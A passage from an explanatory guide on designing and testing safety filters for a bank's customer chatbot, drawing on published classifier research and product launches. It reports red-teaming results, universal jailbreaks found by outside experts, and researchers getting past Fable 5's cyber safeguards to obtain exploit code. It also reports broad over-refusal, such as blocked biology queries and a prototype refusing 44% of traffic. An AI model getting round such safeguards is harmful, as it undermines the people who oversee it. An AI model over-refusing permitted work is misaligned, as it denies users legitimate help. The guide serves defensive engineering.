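The probe needed only about a quarter of the training data, and more examples didn't improve it. In tests on stored attacks, it worked well alongside the larger classifier because the two tended to make different mistakes, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers. The bank could build a probe only if it had access to its chatbot's internal activations, which hosted models don't usually provide. Without that access, it could still build a cascade in which a small classifier runs first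 and an LLM judge reviews the doubtful cases.

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Tests of the preceding cascade show why the choice of attackers matters. Bounty participants found no attack that got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

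Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations for red teaming various versions of the system, including the British and American government institutes that test AI, but don't publish those testers' results separately. Most of the evidence on robustness therefore comes from Anthropic's own programmes. Red teaming can show that a system has a vulnerability and roughly how hard it was to find, but it can't rule out others.

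### Refusals in production

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. In this shadow deployment, the classifiers scored real conversations without controlling them. Such a test is more informative than one on synthetic prompts, and Singapore's off-topic filter has no published test of this kind.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals from a chemical weapons filter, measured on 5,000 conversations. A closer comparison is with the researchers' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that, the rate fell by about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less.

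Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so calculating a false-refusal rate would require reviewing the refused conversations.

A low refusal rate can even mean that a filter is missing many violations. If $q$ is the share of requests that the filter refuses and $\pi$ is the share that violates the policy, its recall can't exceed $q/\pi$. Suppose one in 1,000 of the bank's requests violates the policy and the filter refuses one in 2,000. Even if every refusal is correct, the filter misses at least half of the violations.

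A more recent record has the same limitation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic then rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology queries went to the weaker model about 85% less often in its testing.

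This is good evidence that a rewritten policy and new data can remove many refusals within weeks. Anthropic verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with both harmful and beneficial uses, but didn't report a miss rate. The new policy also deliberately allows more requests. Without miss rates from before and after the change, it's impossible to tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from greater permissiveness.

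### Finding the misses

Staff can review the record of every refusal, but a violation the filter misses looks like any other conversation. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden and the filter misses 10% of those, staff would have to read about 10,000 conversations that the filter allowed to find one miss. The bank could find more misses with the same effort by reading the conversations that scored just below the threshold, plus a small random sample in case the filter gave some violations very low scores.

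Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation has ended, when speed no longer matters. According to its safeguards report, Anthropic combines this with a permanent bug bounty and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks. The bank could have a stronger LLM judge review each day's replies overnight and have staff check what it flags. Ideally, the judge and the filter's training labels would come from different companies.

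None of this helps with traffic that never reaches the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, based on a risk report by Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so refusal records would not have revealed the problem. The bank could catch a similar fault by comparing the number of requests its chatbot answered each day with the number its filter scored.

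## Launching sooner or waiting for a better guardrail

The bank can start red teaming before launch, but it can only collect production records afterward, so at some point it has to deploy a filter that hasn't been tried with real customers.

The best reason to launch early is that there may otherwise be no guardrail. If the chatbot is already live without a filter, one that catches 80% of forbidden requests helps from its first day. Customers who can't use the bank's chatbot may instead ask a general one about their savings, and that chatbot won't have the bank's policy. Real use also provides the kinds of requests that the generator leaves out.

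The case for waiting is strongest when the bank can't undo the harm. A customer who sells a fund on the chatbot's advice may not be able to buy it back at the same price, and retraining the filter next month won't help them. The synthetic-to-real gap makes this risk easy to underestimate when the filter scores well on synthetic data. But the gap also weakens the case for waiting if the bank would spend the time generating more synthetic data, because it would measure any improvement with a test that misses the same failures as before.

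### An illustrative decision

The figures in this example are invented. The bank expects 100,000 requests a week, of which 500 violate its policy, and the filter currently has 80% recall. The bank has three options:

- **Launch now.** The filter misses 100 violations a week for four weeks, until real data raise its recall to 95%.
- **Wait four weeks for more synthetic data.** Recall rises to 85%, so the filter misses 75 violations a week during its first four weeks of use.
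- **Run a pilot on 5% of traffic for four weeks, then launch.** The pilot produces about 100 real violations, of which the filter misses about 20.

The table assumes that the pilot's data also raise recall to 95%.

| | Launch now | Wait | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in weeks 1–4 | 400 | 0 | 20 |
| Misses in weeks 5–8 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Total misses | 500 | 300 | 120 |
| Permitted requests received in weeks 1–4 | 398,000 | 0 | 19,900 |

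Waiting leads to 200 fewer misses than launching now. Half of that reduction comes from the better filter and half from running the chatbot for four fewer weeks. If the extra synthetic data raised the synthetic score but left real recall at 80%, waiting would avoid only 100 misses.

Suppose each permitted request is worth £1 to the bank and its customers, and ignore false refusals. Launching now is then worth £398,000 more than waiting but produces 200 extra misses, so it is better if an average miss costs less than £1,990. Compared with the pilot, launching now is worth £378,100 more but produces 380 extra misses, so the break-even cost per miss falls to £995. The pilot is better than waiting however much a miss costs, because it serves more customers and produces fewer misses.

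### When one miss is catastrophic

An average cost is a poor guide if a few misses cause most of the damage. Suppose one miss in 1,000 causes irreversible harm. The chance of at least one such miss in eight weeks is 39% if the bank launches now, 26% if it waits and 11% if it runs the pilot first. Even at 95% recall, the filter would miss 1,300 violations a year, with a 73% chance that at least one of them causes irreversible harm.

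If the bank can't accept that risk, five more points of recall won't change the decision. The bank needs to limit the harm a miss can do. For example, it could prevent the chatbot from placing orders, or block every question about pensions until it has a better filter for them. If every miss were catastrophic, even the pilot's 20 misses would be too many, so the bank would have to test the chatbot with its own staff or have a person approve each reply before a customer sees it.

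### When the pilot is too small

Launching to everyone would produce 2,000 real violations in four weeks, while the pilot would produce 100, so it's optimistic to assume that the pilot would also raise recall to 95%. But if it raises recall above 86%, it still leads to fewer misses over the eight weeks than waiting does.

A sample of 100 violations is also small for measuring recall. If the filter catches 80 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, which is too wide to distinguish an 80% filter from an 85% one. A type of request that makes up 2% of violations has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample. If only one request in 10,000 violated the policy, the pilot would produce two violations.

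One advantage of the pilot over a full launch is that staff could read every request and find nearly every miss. At 30 seconds per request, reading all 20,000 would take about 170 hours, while reading the 400,000 in a full launch would take more than 3,300. The bank should choose the pilot customers at random, since volunteers may ask different questions. If violations are rare, it can run the pilot for longer or expand it in stages. If it already has a live chat staffed by people, the filter could score those messages before the chatbot launches, without exposing anyone to a miss.

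### Classifiers that read the policy

The bank can shorten the wait by using a classifier that takes the written policy as input with each request. When the retiree's question reveals a gap, compliance staff edit the policy and the classifier applies the new version immediately. They still need to test the edit, but they don't need new training data.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It follows the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI first trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy labelling tasks.

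*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller alternative from the French company Mistral AI. The classifier takes a general instruction, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this message ask for investment advice?" and the content to check. It then compares its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

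If the raw score for "yes" is 1.2 points higher than the raw score for "no", $s$ is 0.77, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flags the request. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* lists one 16-gigabyte graphics processor as the hardware requirement.

Most of its 54.1 million training examples come from public datasets, but 4.4 million are synthetic. A language model makes these by rewriting a safe text so that it violates one category but not a neighbouring one, then writing a question about each category. The training label is "yes" for the first question and "no" for the second. Because both questions are about the same text, the classifier can't succeed by recognising generally alarming content. In the bank's near-miss pairs, by contrast, the request changes and the rule stays the same.

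| | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 20 billion |
| Content it can check | Text and images | Text |
| Output | A score from one token | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| Average F1 on text safety benchmarks | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| F1 on a test of adaptation to different policies | 91.3% | 94.1% |

Mistral AI ran both tests. The adaptation test uses synthetic data, but its categories and the models that generated it differ from those used for training. Calvi and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's lead partly to its reasoning, which also makes it much slower.

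On a related validation set, adding the synthetic examples raised Shieldstral's F1 from 61.1% to 84.4%. About 62% of the set's labels are violations, so flagging everything would score about 77%, which makes the gain less impressive. The version with the synthetic examples wrongly flagged about half of the non-violations. Merging it with two other versions of the model raised F1 to 88.7% and reduced the wrong flags to about one in eight non-violations.

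None of this shows which classifier would suit the bank. Its policy has detailed clauses, such as the one that lets the chatbot quote a holding period but not apply it to the customer. The adaptation test gave Shieldstral one short question per category, so it isn't clear how well it would handle those clauses. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b handled Cisco's long policies well but was less accurate than the fine-tuned 14B model on all four human-labelled tests in *BARRED*.

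Applying several policies in one prompt is harder. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports accuracies of 43.6% for the 20B model and 46.3% for the 120B model on a test that counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about every policy. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this. A model that was right about each of five policies 85% of the time, independently, would score 44%.

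OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The bank has no such dataset yet, so it could launch with a classifier that reads the policy and train a dedicated one later. Writing out its reasoning slows gpt-oss-safeguard down, so the bank could send it only doubtful requests, much as OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. If the bank already runs its own classifier, it could add a small network for each new rule, as Ant Group does.

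### Strict first thresholds

The bank could also launch with a low threshold and raise it later. Suppose the lower threshold raises recall from 80% to 92% but triples false refusals, as in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. Misses fall from 100 to 40 a week, while false refusals rise from about 5,000 to 14,900. That is 166 extra refusals for each miss avoided, which may be acceptable if the chatbot offers the customer a factsheet or a member of staff instead. The refusal rate can still be too high, as it was for Anthropic's prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic.

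Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a broad block on biology queries rather than wait for more precise safeguards, which it says would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". Users in other fields therefore got the model sooner. Even after the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

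The bank could make a similar choice by leaving pensions out of the first release. This makes most sense if the risky topic is a small part of the service and easy to recognise.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an even larger "safety margin" for cybersecurity than in earlier launches, meaning that the classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Amazon researchers still found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so three days after launch it suspended access for everyone.

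Anthropic considers the bypass minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Even so, Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July. The government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, so the public explanation comes mainly from the company. A bank estimating the cost of a miss should therefore consider how a regulator might react, even to a miss the bank's staff think is harmless.

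Anthropic trained another classifier before the model returned. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### Restricted access

Another way to launch sooner is to give fewer people access to the riskiest functions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that Astra reached this level and that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

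OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The broadly released version can review code for security flaws and patch them but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A small group of testers gets first access for more advanced work. OpenAI warned before launch that the safeguards would probably cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

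Filters were only one part of this decision, because OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse more. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's own refusals can leave little for a guardrail to stop, as they did with Sol. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders either Sol without its system-level guardrails or a separate model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the separate model as trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Sol answered 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests in its public version and 2% in the version for defenders, while the separate model answered 95%. Removing the guardrails barely changed Sol's result because Sol refused nearly all of these requests anyway. The bank should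 measure how many of the violations its filter stops are ones the main model would have answered.

The bank could open its chatbot first to staff, then to a random group of customers and finally to everyone. Staff are the safest testers but the least representative, since they know the policy and the product names. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. The bank could do the same for customers who repeatedly try to get around its filter, though it would need a way to correct mistaken flags.

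The Fable 5 and Astra cases document decisions about guardrails, but neither company attributes those decisions to synthetic data.

### Collecting data after launch

At 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the filter blocks 400 violations and about 5,000 permitted requests each week. It allows about 94,600 requests, including 100 violations. If staff label only the blocked requests, every violation they find will be one the filter caught, so its recall will look perfect. They will find about twelve permitted requests for every violation. If the bank retrains the filter on these labels alone, it may learn mainly to block less, with no examples of the violations it missed.

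The labels therefore also have to cover requests that scored just below the threshold and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 10,000 allowed requests scored just below the threshold, and staff read a random 1,000 of them and find six misses. Each miss represents about ten in that group, so the estimated total is 60. Staff also read a random 1,000 of the other 84,600 allowed requests and find no misses. Finding none in 1,000 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 250 more misses. The bank should keep adding to the random sample each week, even if it finds no misses in most weeks.

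The input filter also limits the data available for the output filter, because the main model never replies to blocked requests. The bank could have the main model reply to a sample of these requests without showing the replies to customers. This would provide new examples for the output filter and show which requests the main model would have refused by itself.

Real requests raise privacy problems that synthetic ones mostly avoid. Customers may mention account numbers, health problems or details of a divorce. The bank needs a lawful basis for reusing such messages, and it must limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Sending them to an outside LLM judge shares them with another company. If customers can opt out, the sample may under-represent people with sensitive problems.

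Deleting personal details can change a label, too. "I retire in two years" is personal information, but it also makes the retiree's question difficult. A language model could replace it with an invented detail of the same kind, such as "I retire in three years", and staff could check that the label still applies. The model should keep spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, because they are much of what makes the real examples useful.

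### Tests before each update

The bank can then retrain the filter on the labelled requests, synthetic variations of its mistakes and the original data. The abstract for Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's SecWest talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, outlines a similar loop. The model is first trained on synthetic data, and after launch, automated attackers keep looking for attacks it misses. Confirmed misses and wrongly blocked prompts are used for retraining, and a new version replaces the old one only if recall doesn't fall and false positives stay within a fixed limit. The abstract gives no results, but checking both measures before replacing a filter is sensible. The fix for Fable 5 stopped the reported bypass but also blocked more harmless coding requests, which a test of misses alone wouldn't have detected.

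OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests that check whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still fail. Half the prompts in OpenAI's tests with stored jailbreaks come from an attacking model that it didn't use to make training data. The card also describes tests built from difficult production conversations that OpenAI's existing models hadn't handled well, and separate checks for unnecessary refusals. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations don't represent ordinary traffic.

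A test made from an old filter's mistakes favours almost any replacement. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of violations but make different mistakes. On a test of only the first filter's misses, the first would score 0% and the second perhaps 80%, even though neither is better overall. The bank should therefore keep two tests. The first would contain past failures, so that staff notice if any return. Staff would use the second, a random sample of recent requests plus violations from the pilot, to decide whether the new filter is better. Neither test should contain examples the bank used in retraining, or variations of them.

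Staff should also compare the old and new filters case by case. A new filter that catches six violations the old one missed, but misses four the old one caught, has slightly better recall. If the four new misses all concern pensions, the bank may still want to keep the old filter.

### Preferences from users

If the bank has a reward model, its customers can also supply preference pairs. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users know their own questions better than hired annotators do, but have little reason to choose carefully.

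They suggest generating the two replies with different models and using each person's choices to estimate how carefully they read. Suppose careful judges prefer model A's reply in a share $\mu$ of comparisons. If $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful judgement, then

$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.7, a careful user chooses A 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Suppose half of users are careful and half click at random. A user who chooses A in 14 of 20 comparisons then has an 84% chance of being careful, while one who chooses A in 10 has a 15% chance. If both replies came from equally good models, $\mu$ would be 0.5 and we couldn't use the choices to tell careful users from random clickers.

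The bank would need an outside estimate of $\mu$, because it can't tell from the choices alone whether users are careful and slightly prefer A or inattentive and strongly prefer it. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few tens of expert-labelled comparisons. They report that filtering out inattentive users' choices improved the models trained on the rest.

The method may work less well for a bank than for a general chatbot. Many customers will ask only one or two questions a year, which is too few to judge how attentive they are. The simplest version also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. If most customers prefer long explanations but some consistently prefer short ones, the second group will look careless, and the bank may discard their choices.

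These preferences also cannot replace the written policy, since many customers would like a chatbot that tells them what to buy. The bank should run the output filter on both replies first and ask customers to choose only when both pass. It can then use their choices to train the reward model to score permitted answers for clarity and usefulness, while compliance staff continue to decide what the policy permits.
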